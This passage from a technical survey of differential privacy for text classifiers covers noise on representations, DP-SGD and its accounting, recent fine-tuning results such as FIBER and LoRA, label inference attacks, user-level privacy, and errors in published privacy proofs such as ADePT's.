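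| 0.1 | 90.7% | 0.016 | 10.70 | 83.9% | 65.5 |
| 1 | 49.9% | 0.01 | 10.40 | 82.4% | 0 |
| No noise | 92.9% | – | – | 87.8% | 68.4 |

With a penalty weight of 0.01 or less, NVDP also came close to ordinary BERT on most of the other GLUE tasks, with 83.0% against 81.2% on a paraphrase test and 89.5% against 89.0% on QNLI. These figures are from the best of five runs. In the last noisy row for QQP, the classifier labeled almost every pair "not a duplicate", which lowered accuracy by only 5.4 points but reduced F1 from 68.4 to 0.

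The Bayesian ε barely changes with the noise. It is still 10.40 on SST-2 when the classifier does no better than guessing and the output contains almost no information about the text. Most of this value probably comes from the conversion formula, since ln(1/δ) divided by the order 1.1 is 10.5 for δ = 10⁻⁵. A Bayesian ε of 10.9 is therefore of little use for judging how much a text leaks.

The divergence does respond, but the reported values are too small to be consistent with the accuracy. By Pinsker's inequality, if two output distributions have a divergence of D, the probability of any yes-or-no decision differs between them by at most √(D/2), which is 31 percentage points for D = 0.19. If no two SST-2 sentences differed by more than that, a classifier could label at most about 65% of them correctly, yet NVDP reached 91.7%. At a divergence of 0.016, the limit is about 54%, but the reported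 accuracy is 90.7%.

Either the calculation underestimates the divergence, or clean information still reached the classifier by another route. A simpler method in the same experiments suggests an underestimate. It added Gaussian noise of a fixed size to a single vector per text and reached 91.3% on SST-2 with a largest divergence of 2.30, but the limit for that kind of noise at 2.30 is about 85%. Even if 2.30 were correct, it would correspond to an ordinary ε of about 10 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

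## Adding noise to the gradients

Representation noise has to be large enough to hide each message by itself. A party that holds all the messages can instead add noise to a total over thousands of them, so each message needs far less noise. This is the main argument for gradient noise, and its supporters accept that it requires a trusted party with the raw data. The hospital is a natural candidate because it already keeps its patients' messages as medical records, and its staff have to read them to treat patients. The remaining risk is that the classifier leaks the messages after the hospital shares it with other clinics or someone steals it.

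The guarantee covers the text and the label together. It applies to the finished model, so any later use of the model is post-processing and doesn't weaken the guarantee. The classifier also receives new messages unaltered, so the accuracy limit for locally protected messages does not apply.

### One step of DP-SGD

The standard method is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, credit it to three groups, among them Abadi and colleagues, who applied it to deep learning in 2016. At each training step, the software does the following:

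1. Draw a random batch. Each of the N training messages enters it with probability B/N, where B is the average batch size.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each message in the batch. Ordinary training needs only their average.
3. Clip each gradient to length C. If a gradient is longer than C, shrink it to length C without changing its direction, and otherwise leave it alone.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
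5. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σC to every number in the sum. σ is called the noise multiplier.
6. Divide by B and use the result to move the parameters, as ordinary training would use the ordinary gradient.

Suppose the model has only two parameters, C and σ are both 1, and the batch has two messages. The patient's message has the gradient (3, 4). Its length is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the software multiplies it by 1/5 and gets (0.6, 0.8). The other message has the gradient (0.3, −0.4), whose length is 0.5, so it stays as it is. The clipped gradients add up to (0.9, 0.4). The software draws the noise values −0.5 and 0.9, adds them to get (0.4, 1.3), and divides by 2 to get (0.2, 0.65).

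Clipping reduced the patient's gradient from ten times the length of the other one to twice its length. Removing her message would change the sum by at most C, whatever she wrote, and this limit on sensitivity makes the privacy proof simple. The noise distorted the step badly because the batch was so small. With 2,000 messages, the sum could have a length of up to 2,000, while the noise added to each number would still have a standard deviation of 1.

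### Counting the privacy loss over many steps

Every step uses the private messages again, so the budgets add up under composition. In *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Yu, Naik and colleagues (2022) trained on the SST-2 film reviews for 20 epochs with a batch size of 2,000 and σ = 0.92, or about 670 steps, and reported a total budget of 6.7. If every review took part in every step, each step would have a budget of about 4.8 at δ = 10⁻⁵, and simply adding these budgets would give more than 3,000.

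Random sampling accounts for part of the difference. Each review had only a 3% chance of being in a given batch, so most steps contained no information about it, and an observer could not tell which steps did. In general, sampling at this rate reduces a step's privacy budget from 1 to ln(1 + 0.03 × (e − 1)), or about 0.05.

The rest comes from cancellation. An observer's evidence about one review at one step is the logarithm of the ratio between how likely the noisy gradient is with the review in the dataset and how likely it is without it. Because the noise is random, this evidence sometimes favors the right conclusion about whether the review was included and sometimes the wrong one. Much of it therefore cancels over hundreds of steps, whereas simple addition assumes the worst case at every step.

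A program called a privacy accountant tracks the total privacy loss from training, and accountants differ in precision. For one of Li and colleagues' SST-2 runs, an accountant based on Rényi divergence gave ε = 8. For the same run, a more exact numerical method gave 6.69, and an approximation based on the central limit theorem gave 4.33. The first two are upper bounds, but the approximation can underestimate ε. Part of the apparent progress in published budgets therefore comes from better accounting. Yu and colleagues took their noise multipliers from earlier work that had reported ε = 8, and their lower figure is mainly due to a newer accountant.

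The hospital has to choose the number of steps before it starts training, because σ depends on that number. If it wants to train for longer, it must add more noise at each step or accept a larger ε. With randomised labels, extra epochs don't increase ε.

### Why large models looked hopeless

The length of the noise vector is about σC√p, where p is the number of parameters. For BERT's 110 million parameters and σ = 0.92, it is about 9,600C. Even if all 2,000 clipped gradients in a batch pointed in the same direction, their sum would be at most 2,000C long, so the noise would be almost five times as long as the signal. With a batch of 32, a common size in ordinary fine-tuning, it would be about 300 times as long. Many researchers concluded that DP-SGD could not train large models well.

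Early results seemed to confirm this. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned all 125 million parameters of RoBERTa-base, a version of BERT with more thorough pre-training, on four GLUE tasks: SST-2, QQP, QNLI and MNLI. At ε = 6.7, DP-SGD averaged 68.5% accuracy across the four tasks, compared with 91.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. On MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, DP-SGD reached 53.1%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

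### What changed in 2021 and 2022

Li and colleagues showed that developers had been using the wrong settings for private training. They had carried over the small batches and small learning rates normally used in fine-tuning. A larger batch requires a larger σ, because each message is used more often, but σ grows more slowly than the batch does, so the noise in the averaged gradient, σC/B, shrinks. Li and colleagues got the best results with large batches and large learning rates together.

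They also recommended a small clipping threshold C. The noise is proportional to C, so a value far above the usual gradient length adds noise for no benefit. Their best models clipped almost every gradient throughout training, so the gradients from different messages had nearly the same length and differed mainly in direction.

A third change was to classify film reviews by predicting a hidden word instead of adding a new output layer, which starts from random values and has to be trained on noisy gradients alone. Li and colleagues added "It is" and a hidden word after each review and compared the model's probabilities for "awesome" and "terrible". The model had already been trained to predict hidden words in pre-training. The change raised accuracy on SST-2 by 3 to 5 points.

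With these changes, DP-SGD on all of RoBERTa-base's parameters averaged 87.3% on the same four tasks, at a privacy budget close to the one that gave 68.5%. Yu and colleagues later attributed their low score to unsuitable settings and numerical precision problems.

Their own solution was to train fewer parameters. The most successful version on larger models was LoRA, which freezes the pre-trained weights and adds to each weight matrix the product of two thin trainable matrices. A 768 by 768 matrix has 589,824 numbers, while two thin matrices of width 16 have 24,576 in total. The product starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pre-trained model, and the noise affects only the small addition. Private LoRA averaged 87.2% on RoBERTa-base at ε = 6.7 and trained less than 1% as many parameters as the full model has.

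Both groups also found that larger models lost less accuracy. On MNLI, private training lowered Yu and colleagues' accuracy by 4.1 points with RoBERTa-base and 2.4 points with RoBERTa-large, which has 355 million parameters. The noise vector gets longer as parameters are added, so its length cannot determine accuracy. One likely reason is that the noise spreads evenly over all directions, so its standard deviation along any useful direction is σC regardless of the number of parameters. The gradients of 2,000 messages can add up to far more than that. Yu and colleagues left a full explanation as an open question.

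All these results depend on pre-training with public text, which the privacy guarantee does not cover. Li and colleagues point out that internet text can contain personal information, and they recommend pre-training on more carefully selected text for real applications.

### Current scores

The accuracy gap has since become much smaller at a much stricter privacy budget. In *FIBER*, Dm, Do and colleagues (2026) improved the optimiser, the part of the training software that turns gradients into parameter changes.

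The usual optimiser, AdamW, divides each parameter's average gradient by the square root of its average squared gradient, so that parameters with small gradients still move. Privacy noise increases the average squared gradient, so these parameters move less. For example, if a parameter's gradient is always 0.001, the division gives 1 without noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 raises the average square from 0.000001 to 0.000101, so the division gives about 0.1 and the parameter moves a tenth as far.

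FIBER first smooths the noisy gradients over successive steps, which at its usual setting removes about 15% of the noise variance. It then subtracts the remaining noise variance, about 0.000085 in the example, from the average squared gradient. An earlier correction, designed for unsmoothed gradients, would subtract 0.0001, which is more than the noise variance left after smoothing. FIBER also computes two gradients for each message, one at the current parameters and one slightly further in the direction of the last step, and clips their weighted average. The smoothing and the correction use only gradients that are already private, so they need no extra privacy budget.

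The table shows scores for LoRA on the four GLUE tasks. For a task with n training examples, δ is 1/n^1.1, which is roughly 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ across the tasks. DiSK is an earlier optimiser that also uses smoothing and two gradients but lacks FIBER's correction. The averages are simple means of the four scores.

| Model and method | ε | MNLI | QNLI | SST-2 | QQP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
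| RoBERTa-base, private LoRA | 1 | 81.1 | 85.5 | 90.9 | 83.9 | 85.4 |
| RoBERTa-base, DiSK | 1 | 84.7 | 90.3 | 92.9 | 87.8 | 88.9 |
| RoBERTa-base, FIBER | 1 | 84.8 | 90.2 | 93.1 | 88.5 | 89.2 |
| RoBERTa-base, FIBER | 6.7 | 86.2 | 91.1 | 93.1 | 89.4 | 90.0 |
| RoBERTa-base, ordinary fine-tuning | – | 87.6 | 92.8 | 94.8 | 91.9 | 91.8 |
| RoBERTa-large, FIBER | 1 | 88.8 | 92.5 | 95.3 | 89.4 | 91.5 |
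| RoBERTa-large, ordinary fine-tuning | – | 90.3 | 94.7 | 96.4 | 92.2 | 93.4 |

At ε = 1, FIBER on RoBERTa-base was 1.7 points below ordinary fine-tuning on SST-2 and 2.6 to 3.4 points below it on the other tasks. The larger model trained with privacy came within half a point of the smaller model trained without it. DiSK already achieves most of the improvement over private LoRA, and the remaining difference may be chance, since Dm and colleagues repeated only image experiments with several random seeds. FIBER did about as well when it trained all the parameters of RoBERTa-base, scoring 83.0 on MNLI and 90.5 on QNLI, which supports Li and colleagues' view that it isn't necessary to train only a few parameters.

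Two details make the comparison less exact. Dm and colleagues describe the QQP scores as F1, but 91.9 is the accuracy that Yu and colleagues gave for ordinary fine-tuning, so the column may mix two measures. They also tried 100 combinations of settings for each method and reported the best one. The stated ε covers a single training run, so if the hospital ran the same search on its own messages, each trial would reveal a little more about them. Li and colleagues avoided most of this extra privacy loss by tuning on a text-generation task and reusing the settings for classification.

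These figures weaken one argument for representation noise. Du and colleagues cited the 68.5% average as evidence that DP-SGD loses too much accuracy. *DP-Forward* (Du, Yue and colleagues, 2023) made the same argument with 65.7%, apparently from the same table, which also contained the 87.2% for private LoRA. With FIBER, the gap to ordinary fine-tuning on RoBERTa-base has fallen from 23.3 points at ε = 6.7 to 2.6 points at ε = 1. The other arguments for representation noise, such as not having to trust the hospital, do not depend on these scores.

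### Choosing which layers or directions to train

LoRA restricts the form of the changes to a model, while *DP-SelFT* (Sha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restricts which layers change. In its analysis of a single training step, the damage from noise grows in proportion to the number of trainable parameters, but freezing layers discards the part of the gradient that would have improved them. A good choice of layers to train therefore keeps most of the useful gradient in few parameters.

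Choosing layers by looking at the private data would use up budget, so DP-SelFT does most of the work on artificial data:

1. A commercial language model writes candidate texts from general prompts, without seeing any private text.
2. The method spends a budget of 0.3 on building a synthetic dataset from them with the help of the private data.
3. It trains different sets of layers briefly on the synthetic data and adds the most harmful disturbance it can find of the same size as the coming privacy noise.
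4. It keeps the set that does best on held-out synthetic data and trains those layers on the private data with the remaining budget.

Steps 3 and 4 choose the layers from a dataset that is already private, so the choice is post-processing and adds no privacy loss. The disturbance was essential for choosing layers well. On MNLI at ε = 1, DP-SelFT reached 77.0% accuracy, compared with 76.3% from training every layer. Choosing layers by trials without the disturbance gave 67.0%.

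Sha and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on only 1,024 examples per task, at δ = 10⁻⁵. Averaged over SST-2, QQP, MNLI and SST-5 (a version of SST with five grades of sentiment), DP-SelFT reached 74.5% at ε = 1, compared with 73.5% for the best alternative. The improvement is small, but the dataset size is closer to what a hospital might have than GLUE's 67,000 to nearly 400,000 examples. DP-SelFT's 94.2% on SST-2 was only about a point below FIBER's score with the full dataset, but its 77.0% on MNLI was nearly 12 points below. Part of the MNLI gap would exist without privacy, since MNLI is harder to learn from 1,024 examples.

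Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, reduce the gradient much further, to 32 numbers, or 64 for MNLI. Their method, DP-SFT, first fine-tunes the model for one epoch, records how the parameters move, and extracts the main directions of this movement, which form a subspace. During private training, it measures each message's gradient along these directions only, clips the resulting numbers, adds noise to them, and converts them back into changes to the full model.

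The results depend on how the method finds the directions. The table shows accuracy on RoBERTa-base at ε = 4.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDb | QNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.1% | 94.2% | 92.5% | 87.8% |
| DP-SFT, main results | 93.2% | 93.5% | 92.1% | 86.8% |
| DP-SFT, directions found with DP-SGD | 78.9% | 86.0% | 65.7% | 35.8% |

In the last row, Zheng and colleagues used a privacy budget of 3 to find the directions and 1 to train, and MNLI accuracy fell almost to chance. The main results evidently use directions found without noise. If those directions come from the private messages, the stated ε does not cover the information they carry into the model, so the scores cannot count as private fine-tuning at ε = 4.

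Zheng and colleagues suggest finding the directions on a similar public dataset instead, which would preserve the guarantee. The method reached 90.1% on SST-2 with directions from IMDb, and 90.9% on IMDb with directions from SST-2. Both scores are good, but both datasets consist of film reviews. A hospital would need public text that resembles messages from patients. The comparison with other private methods is also too favourable to DP-SFT, because Zheng and colleagues ran those methods with a batch size of 32 and C = 10. Their private LoRA scored 34.2% on MNLI at ε = 1, while Dm and colleagues' version reached 81.1%.

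Another approach adjusts C and σ during training. Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues (2025) used a second model to do this in *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, but they tested it on text generation, not classification.

### Costs and gaps in protection

Computing a separate gradient for every message takes a lot of memory and time. A gradient for all of BERT is about 440 megabytes at standard precision, so storing one for each message in a batch of 2,000 would need 880 gigabytes. Software has to process the batch in small groups instead. For RoBERTa-large on SST-2, Yu and colleagues measured 27.9 gigabytes of memory and 715 seconds per epoch for DP-SGD on all parameters, compared with 6.1 gigabytes and 271 seconds for private LoRA.

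Li and colleagues reduced memory use with a technique called ghost clipping. Clipping requires only the length of each message's gradient. Most of BERT's parameters are in layers that multiply an input vector by a matrix. For one word, the gradient for such a matrix has as many entries as the matrix itself, but its length is the length of the input vector multiplied by the length of the gradient at the layer's output. Training already computes both vectors. For a text of many words, a similar formula uses the products between words. Once the software has the lengths, it multiplies each message's loss by the right clipping factor and computes one gradient for the weighted total. This requires an additional pass through the model but uses almost the same amount of memory as ordinary training. FIBER takes longer to train because it computes a second gradient. In a test on a small image model,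 training took about 1.8 times as long as with private AdamW.

The need for a trusted party is harder to remove. Patients' phones could compute the clipped gradients, each add a small share of the noise, and use cryptography to reveal only the total to the hospital. The phones would have to store and run the model during training, and the system would need a way to recover when some disconnect. Each phone's noise is also too small to protect its owner alone, so protection depends on enough other phones following the rules.

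DP-SGD also does not protect the messages that patients send to the finished classifier. In the *DP-Forward* experiments, training with DP-SGD did not prevent two attacks that reconstruct a text from its representation, and it reduced the success of an attack that infers personal attributes by only 15 percentage points, compared with about 41 for DP-Forward. This matters little if the hospital runs the classifier on its own computers, since it receives the messages anyway, but if it rents the classifier as an online service, the company running the service receives every new message in full.

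## What has to be hidden: the label, the word, the document or the person

The same ε protects different facts about a patient depending on where the noise is added. Suppose she has sent the hospital five messages over a year. One describes her insomnia, another names her employer, and all five are labeled "depression: yes".

| Noise in | What the guarantee makes hard to tell apart | What stays exposed |
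|---|---|---|
| Labels | Two labels for the same text | All five texts, word for word |
| Words | Two texts of the same length, less so the further apart their words are in meaning | The number and length of her messages, and the labels unless her phone randomises them too |
| Sentence vector | Two texts, in some versions less so the further apart their vectors are | The number of her messages, and the labels unless her phone randomises them too |
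| Gradients | Two training sets that differ in one message and its label | All five messages inside the hospital, and whatever the classifier picks up from the five together |

Researchers disagree most sharply over label noise, because a text often gives away its own label.

### Guessing a label from the text

A film review that calls the plot "terrible" is almost certainly negative, however much noise the developer adds to its label. *On the Pitfalls of Label Differential Privacy* (2021) made the general objection that an adversary can use the public texts to "un-noise" the labels. In *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?* (2022), Wu, Zhou and colleagues tested the simplest version of the attack, in which the attacker runs the trained classifier on the training examples and takes its predictions as their true labels.

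Wu and colleagues tested classifiers on pictures. At ε = 0.1, which limits the shift in an observer's odds to a factor of 1.11, one classifier correctly classified 87.6% of new pictures, and the attack recovered 86.9% of the training labels. The attack should work on text too. BERT reached 85.5% accuracy on AG News when 70% of its training labels were wrong, so anyone with the articles could use the model to recover most of their true topics.

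Wu and colleagues also proved that no ε above zero limits the attack's accuracy. Their proof uses a dataset in which the text determines the label. Suppose 10,000 reviews each consist of the word "terrible" and are all negative. Randomised response at ε = 0.1 keeps each label with probability 52.5%, so about 5,250 of the noisy labels are negative, give or take 50. A classifier that follows the majority will almost certainly predict "negative", and the attacker then recovers every label. Yet changing any one reviewer's true label would hardly affect the result.

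Gradient noise does not stop this attack either. If a classifier trained with DP-SGD recognises depression well, anyone who has the patient's message can run the classifier on it. The only certain way to prevent this is to release a classifier that has learned nothing.

### What the training labels add

Wu and colleagues therefore argue that accuracy is the wrong measure of a label inference attack. They compare the attacker with the Bayes classifier, which knows how texts and labels are related in general and gives each text its most probable label. It uses nobody's training label. The attack's advantage is the difference between its accuracy and that of the Bayes classifier, and label differential privacy does limit this difference:

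1. Let p be the chance that the attacker guesses a person's label correctly from the trained model.
2. Let q be the chance of the same correct guess if training had used some fixed label in place of hers. The model then contains nothing about her label, so on average the attacker can do no better than the Bayes classifier.
3. Label privacy requires p ≤ e^ε · q. The same rule for wrong guesses requires 1 − q ≤ e^ε · (1 − p).
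4. The gap p − q is largest when both conditions hold with equality, which gives p = e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and q = 1/(1 + e^ε).

The advantage is therefore at most 1 − 2/(1 + e^ε), or 5 percentage points at ε = 0.1, 46 at ε = 1 and 91 at ε = 3. A nonzero δ raises the limit slightly. The proof assumes that each label is independent of the other people's texts and labels. This assumption fails when, for example, five messages come from one depressed patient.

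For two labels and randomised response, *Auditing Privacy Mechanisms via Label Inference Attacks* gives the attacker's exact advantage for each text. At ε = 1, the noisy label is right 73.1% of the time, so the best attacker follows it only when the text alone predicts the true label with less than 73.1% confidence.

| Chance of the likelier label, from the text alone | Best guess without the noisy label | Best guess with it | Advantage |
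|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 73.1% | 23.1 points |
| 60% | 60% | 73.1% | 13.1 points |
| 70% | 70% | 73.1% | 3.1 points |
| 98% | 98% | 98% | 0 |

The label of the "terrible" review, in the last row, is the easiest to guess, and seeing the noisy label doesn't improve the guess. On one dataset in the same paper, the average advantage at ε = 1 was 0.00095, about a tenth of a percentage point, far below the general limit of 46 points.

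Such averages can hide what happens to particular people. The odds always shift by a factor of e^ε, even when the attacker's best guess stays the same. If a cheerful message suggests a 2% chance of depression, a noisy "yes" at ε = 1 raises it to 5%. The attacker still guesses "no" but now has a reason to look more closely at the writer. The paper therefore also measures the shift in the odds, which for randomised response never exceeds the limit set by ε.

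A baseline is also needed when one label is rare. Wu and colleagues attacked models that predict clicks on adverts, where about 97% of the labels are "no click", so always guessing "no click" is about 97% accurate but reveals nothing. They weighted the two labels so that any guess made without looking at the advert would score 0.5. Their baseline was 0.676, the score of the best model they trained on new data it had not seen. The attack barely beat this baseline at ε = 8 and fell below it at ε = 2, although it still labelled about 97% of the records correctly.

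### An audit with a 50% baseline

The Bayes classifier is unknown for real text, and its accuracy differs from one text to the next. Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues (2025), in *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy*, avoid this problem with a game that gives the attacker the same starting chance of being right on every example. They toss a coin for each training text. The attacker sees the true label if it lands heads, and otherwise a label drawn from the probabilities that a second model predicts for that text. The attacker then guesses which kind of label it saw, or declines to guess.

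Kalemaj and colleagues test label privacy by having an attacker guess whether a text's label is the true one or came from a second model. A "terrible" review will usually be labelled "negative" either way, so it doesn't help the attacker. The attacker can gain an advantage only on texts with surprising true labels that the classifier has memorised. The number of correct guesses gives a lower bound on ε. The test doesn't require changing the training data, but it does require a good second model. If the attacker can spot that model's labels without using the classifier, the measured leakage is too high, and if the attack is weak, it is too low.

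For image classifiers trained with four kinds of label privacy, the measured ε was between 0.43 and 0.90 at a stated budget of 1. At a stated budget of 10, it was between 1.86 and 2.22. Classifiers trained without privacy measured only slightly higher, at 2.13 to 2.53, so a budget of 10 gave almost no protection, at least against the attack used to measure ε.

### When the text is public

The reply to the label inference attack assumes that general knowledge is harmless. In 2021 some researchers objected to the US Census Bureau's use of differential privacy because they had found that they could predict voters' ethnicity from surname and address about as accurately with the protected data as with the older data. Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, answered that the system should allow such predictions. The prediction reflects a pattern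 in the whole population, and it can change if a voter moves across the country.

The census argument applies to label noise only if the attacker already had the text. *Label Differential Privacy and Private Training Data Release* (Busa-Fekete, Muñoz Medina and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that publishes X-rays with randomised diagnoses for a machine learning competition. Outsiders had never seen the X-rays, so the release gives them both the image and the noisy label. Patients would probably object if participants could identify their illness from the X-ray.

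The same argument applies to messages. Suppose that 10% of the hospital's patients have depression, but 80% of those who write messages like "nothing seems worth doing" do. Reading such a message raises the odds that a patient has depression from 1:9 to 4:1, a factor of 36. A noisy "yes" at ε = 1 multiplies the odds by another 2.7, which brings the chance of depression to 92%. The hospital is responsible for only the factor of 2.7 if the message was already on a public forum, but for both factors, a total of 98, if it released the message itself.

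Busa-Fekete and colleagues propose a definition that covers both the label and the text. It compares a person who has one label and a text typical of it with a person who has the other label and a text typical of that one. They proved that keeping the texts and randomising the labels cannot meet this definition for every dataset, however large ε is, because a phrase that appears only in messages from depressed patients, for example, reveals the label with certainty. If a mechanism meets the definition at a small enough ε, an attacker can guess labels little better than someone who always picks the most common one. Their own mechanism replaces some training examples with realistic synthetic ones. In their experiments, it was much less vulnerable to label inference, and models trained on its output were nearly as accurate on new examples.

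Besides advertising, label privacy can suit ratings, if the text is a film's description and the label is one viewer's score. A published review with its star rating has no private text or label to protect. Wu and colleagues also include search queries among their examples of suitable data, because the recommendation service already has them. But a search for "can't sleep, feel hopeless" is no more public than a message to a doctor. Label noise would hide from the service whether the searcher clicked a result, but it would not protect the query if the trained model leaked it.

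Wu and colleagues recommend ordinary differential privacy when outsiders do not have the texts, even if only the label is sensitive. Without the text, an attacker can only guess the most common label, which is right 10% of the time if there are ten equally common labels. Ordinary differential privacy limits how much the attacker can improve on this baseline, whereas label privacy does not, because a model can leak the texts, which can reveal the labels. On this reasoning, the hospital should add noise to the gradients or alter the text before it leaves the phone.

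### Whether a yes-or-no label needs protection

Kalemaj and colleagues' test on tweets counts against the argument that a two-valued label is too small a secret to be worth the loss in accuracy, since anyone can guess it correctly half the time and the text often reveals it. They trained a small neural network without differential privacy on tweets labelled positive or negative, using word frequencies as input. It classified new tweets with 80% accuracy, so about one tweet in five had a label that its words did not suggest. With their attack, they measured an ε of 2.34, enough to raise a 50% suspicion to 91%. Two membership inference attacks on the same network gave 0.72 and 2.52. The network was not BERT, and picking the best result over many attack settings may have raised the measured ε slightly, but the classifier had clearly memorised some of the labels.

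Revealing one value may also do more harm than revealing the other. Someone can lose a job over a "yes" for depression but rarely over a "no". No measure of leakage in this section accounts for this difference.

Some companies hide yes-or-no labels in group totals without adding noise. Suppose the hospital published only the number of "yes" labels in each random group of eight patients. If 10% of all labels were "yes", 43% of the groups would contain none, and a total of zero would reveal all eight labels. *Auditing Privacy Mechanisms via Label Inference Attacks* found that randomised response gave better classifiers than unnoised totals for the same shift in the attacker's odds. The two methods were about level only when privacy was measured by the attacker's average advantage. In these tests, noise therefore protected people at least as well as grouping did, and it also came with a privacy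 guarantee.

### From messages to people

Most published budgets cover one text, but the patient wrote five. If her five labels are the same and the phone applies randomised response to each independently at ε = 1, the majority of the reports is right 88% of the time. When the true label is "yes", all five reports are "yes" about one time in five, which raises a 50% suspicion to 99.3%. Her total budget is ε = 5. To keep the total at 1, the phone would need ε = 0.2 per label, and each label would be reported correctly only 55% of the time instead of 73%. If the label is the patient's diagnosis, the phone can randomise it once and attach the result to every message.

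This shortcut does not work for altered words or noisy vectors, because each message is different and needs its own noise, so the privacy budgets add up for as long as the patient keeps writing. A phone that enforced a fixed lifetime budget would have to add more and more noise or eventually stop sending messages.

With gradient noise, extending the guarantee from one message to a person's k messages increases δ as well as ε. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule that (ε, δ) per text becomes kε and δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1) per person. With five messages, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ become ε = 5 and δ = 0.00086, which is larger than 1/n for the hospital's n = 10,000 messages. At ε = 8 per message, the δ for five messages exceeds 1, so the rule guarantees nothing. More precise accounting for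 DP-SGD gives smaller totals.

People contribute very unequal amounts of text, so an average doesn't show the worst cases. In Chua and colleagues' training data, drawn from the emails of the failed energy company Enron, the median sender wrote 2 emails and the most prolific wrote 5,049. The simplest remedy is to keep at most k emails per sender and add enough noise to hide all k.

Chua and colleagues tested GPT-2, a model that writes text, with different numbers of emails per sender (k) and measured perplexity, where lower is better. Without differential privacy, raising k from 2 to 10 lowered perplexity from 23.0 to 19.5. At ε = 1 per sender, perplexity was 35.7 for k = 2, 34.3 for k = 5 and 35.2 for k = 10, so beyond five emails the extra noise outweighed the extra data. These figures do not measure how much accuracy a classifier would lose.

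The alternative is to clip the contribution of each person instead of each text. At every step, user-wise DP-SGD draws a random batch of people, averages the gradients of several texts from each one, and clips that average to length C. The patient then changes the sum by at most C, however many messages she wrote. But random sampling adds less privacy when the batch is made up of people. If 2,000 patients wrote the 10,000 messages, a batch of 300 messages includes any given message 3% of the time, while a batch of 300 patients includes any given patient 15% of the time. A step that would have ε = 1 without sampling has ε = 0.05 in the first case and 0.23 in the second, so the hospital needs more noise or smaller batches to reach the same ε.

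The central approach loses less performance than label noise as each person contributes more examples. In Ghazi and colleagues' advertising test at ε = 1 per user, going from two examples per user to ten lowered the AUC by 0.105 for randomised response and by 0.021 for LabelDP-Pro, which clips per user.

Both remedies require the developer to know who wrote each text. Chua and colleagues used a set of book summaries that did not name the authors, so they had to protect each book instead. Protecting each author still does not protect the people the texts are about. If the patient's sister and employer also write to the hospital about her, removing every message the patient wrote would leave theirs in the training set.

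## Why a guarantee for perturbed text is harder to prove

A stated privacy budget can be relied on only if its proof is correct. For gradient noise, one short proof covers any text, any task and almost any model. Methods that alter words or add noise to vectors each need their own proof, and several of the published ones were wrong.

### The two proofs

DP-SGD's proof depends on clipping, which stops any one message from changing the sum of the gradients by more than a length C that the developer chooses. The noise is proportional to C, and a privacy accountant adds up the privacy loss over the training steps.

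The limit holds whether the message is one word, a thousand words or a string of random characters, because the software enforces it. Nobody has to know how BERT turns a message into a gradient.

A guarantee for perturbed text first needs a definition of which texts are neighbours. The local model usually treats any two texts as neighbours, so a valid proof has to cover every pair, including pairs that have nothing in common. Habernal (2021), in *When differential privacy meets NLP*, shows how many texts this can involve with ATIS, a collection of enquiries to an airline. The enquiries use 941 different words and run to 46 words at most, which allows about 6 × 10¹³⁶ sequences of the full length. Counting only texts that differ in one word as neighbours would not help a method that adds noise to a BERT vector, because any change in the input changes every number in the vector (*User-Entity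 Differential Privacy in Learning Natural Language Models*, 2022).

The proof has to limit how far apart the encoder, the part of the model that turns text into numbers, can place two texts. *DP-BART for Privatized Text Rewriting under Local Differential Privacy* (Igamberdiev and Habernal, 2023) addresses this for BART, a transformer that encodes a text and then generates a new one from the encoding. For a text of only 20 tokens, the smaller BART produces 20 × 768 = 15,360 numbers. Scaling them down to a fixed total length destroyed the useful information even before any noise was added, so Igamberdiev and Habernal instead limited each number separately to between −C and C. Two texts can then differ by at most 2C in each of n numbers, which makes the sensitivity, the largest possible distance between two encoded texts, 2Cn for Laplace noise and 2C√n for Gaussian noise.

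At ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the Gaussian noise needs a standard deviation of half the sensitivity, or 124C for 15,360 numbers, while the numbers themselves never exceed C. Igamberdiev and Habernal halved the noise to 62C by setting about three quarters of the numbers to zero, at the same positions for every text, and retrained BART on public text to make up for the loss. The budget covers the whole text, but a longer text produces more numbers, and each number needs more noise than in a shorter text.

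A guarantee for perturbed text is also harder to prove because a method that replaces words can easily produce an output that is possible for one text and impossible for another, and then no finite ε is large enough. Gaussian noise on gradients avoids this problem because it can turn any sum of gradients into any other. Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum (2022), in *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy*, give the example of a word that is missing from the table of word vectors, as a rare surname may be. The phone then has no vector to add noise to. Leaving the surname in place reveals it, and deleting it shortens the message. In their own tests of a method with a vocabulary of about 10,000 words, Mattern and colleagues left such words unchanged to keep the text readable.

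A system such as DP-BART avoids this last difficulty. It adds noise to the encoder's output and generates the new text from that noisy output alone, so the generation is post-processing and the new text can have any length. The privacy guarantee then depends on bounding the sensitivity of the encoder's output correctly.

### ADePT and the wrong distance

Krishna, Gupta and Dupuy published ADePT, a system of this kind, in 2021. An encoder turns the user's sentence into one vector, and ADePT clips the vector to a Euclidean length of at most C. It then adds Laplace noise to each of the vector's numbers, and a decoder writes a new sentence from the result.

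Krishna and colleagues set the noise for a sensitivity of 2C, reasoning that two vectors of length C or less can be at most 2C apart. That bound holds for straight-line distance, but Laplace noise has to match the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates, which can be larger.

Habernal proved the error with vectors of two numbers:

1. Let one sentence have the vector (2C/3, 2C/3) and another (−2C/3, −2C/3). Each has a length of 0.94C, so clipping does not change them.
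2. They differ by 4C/3 in each number, so the absolute differences add up to 8C/3.
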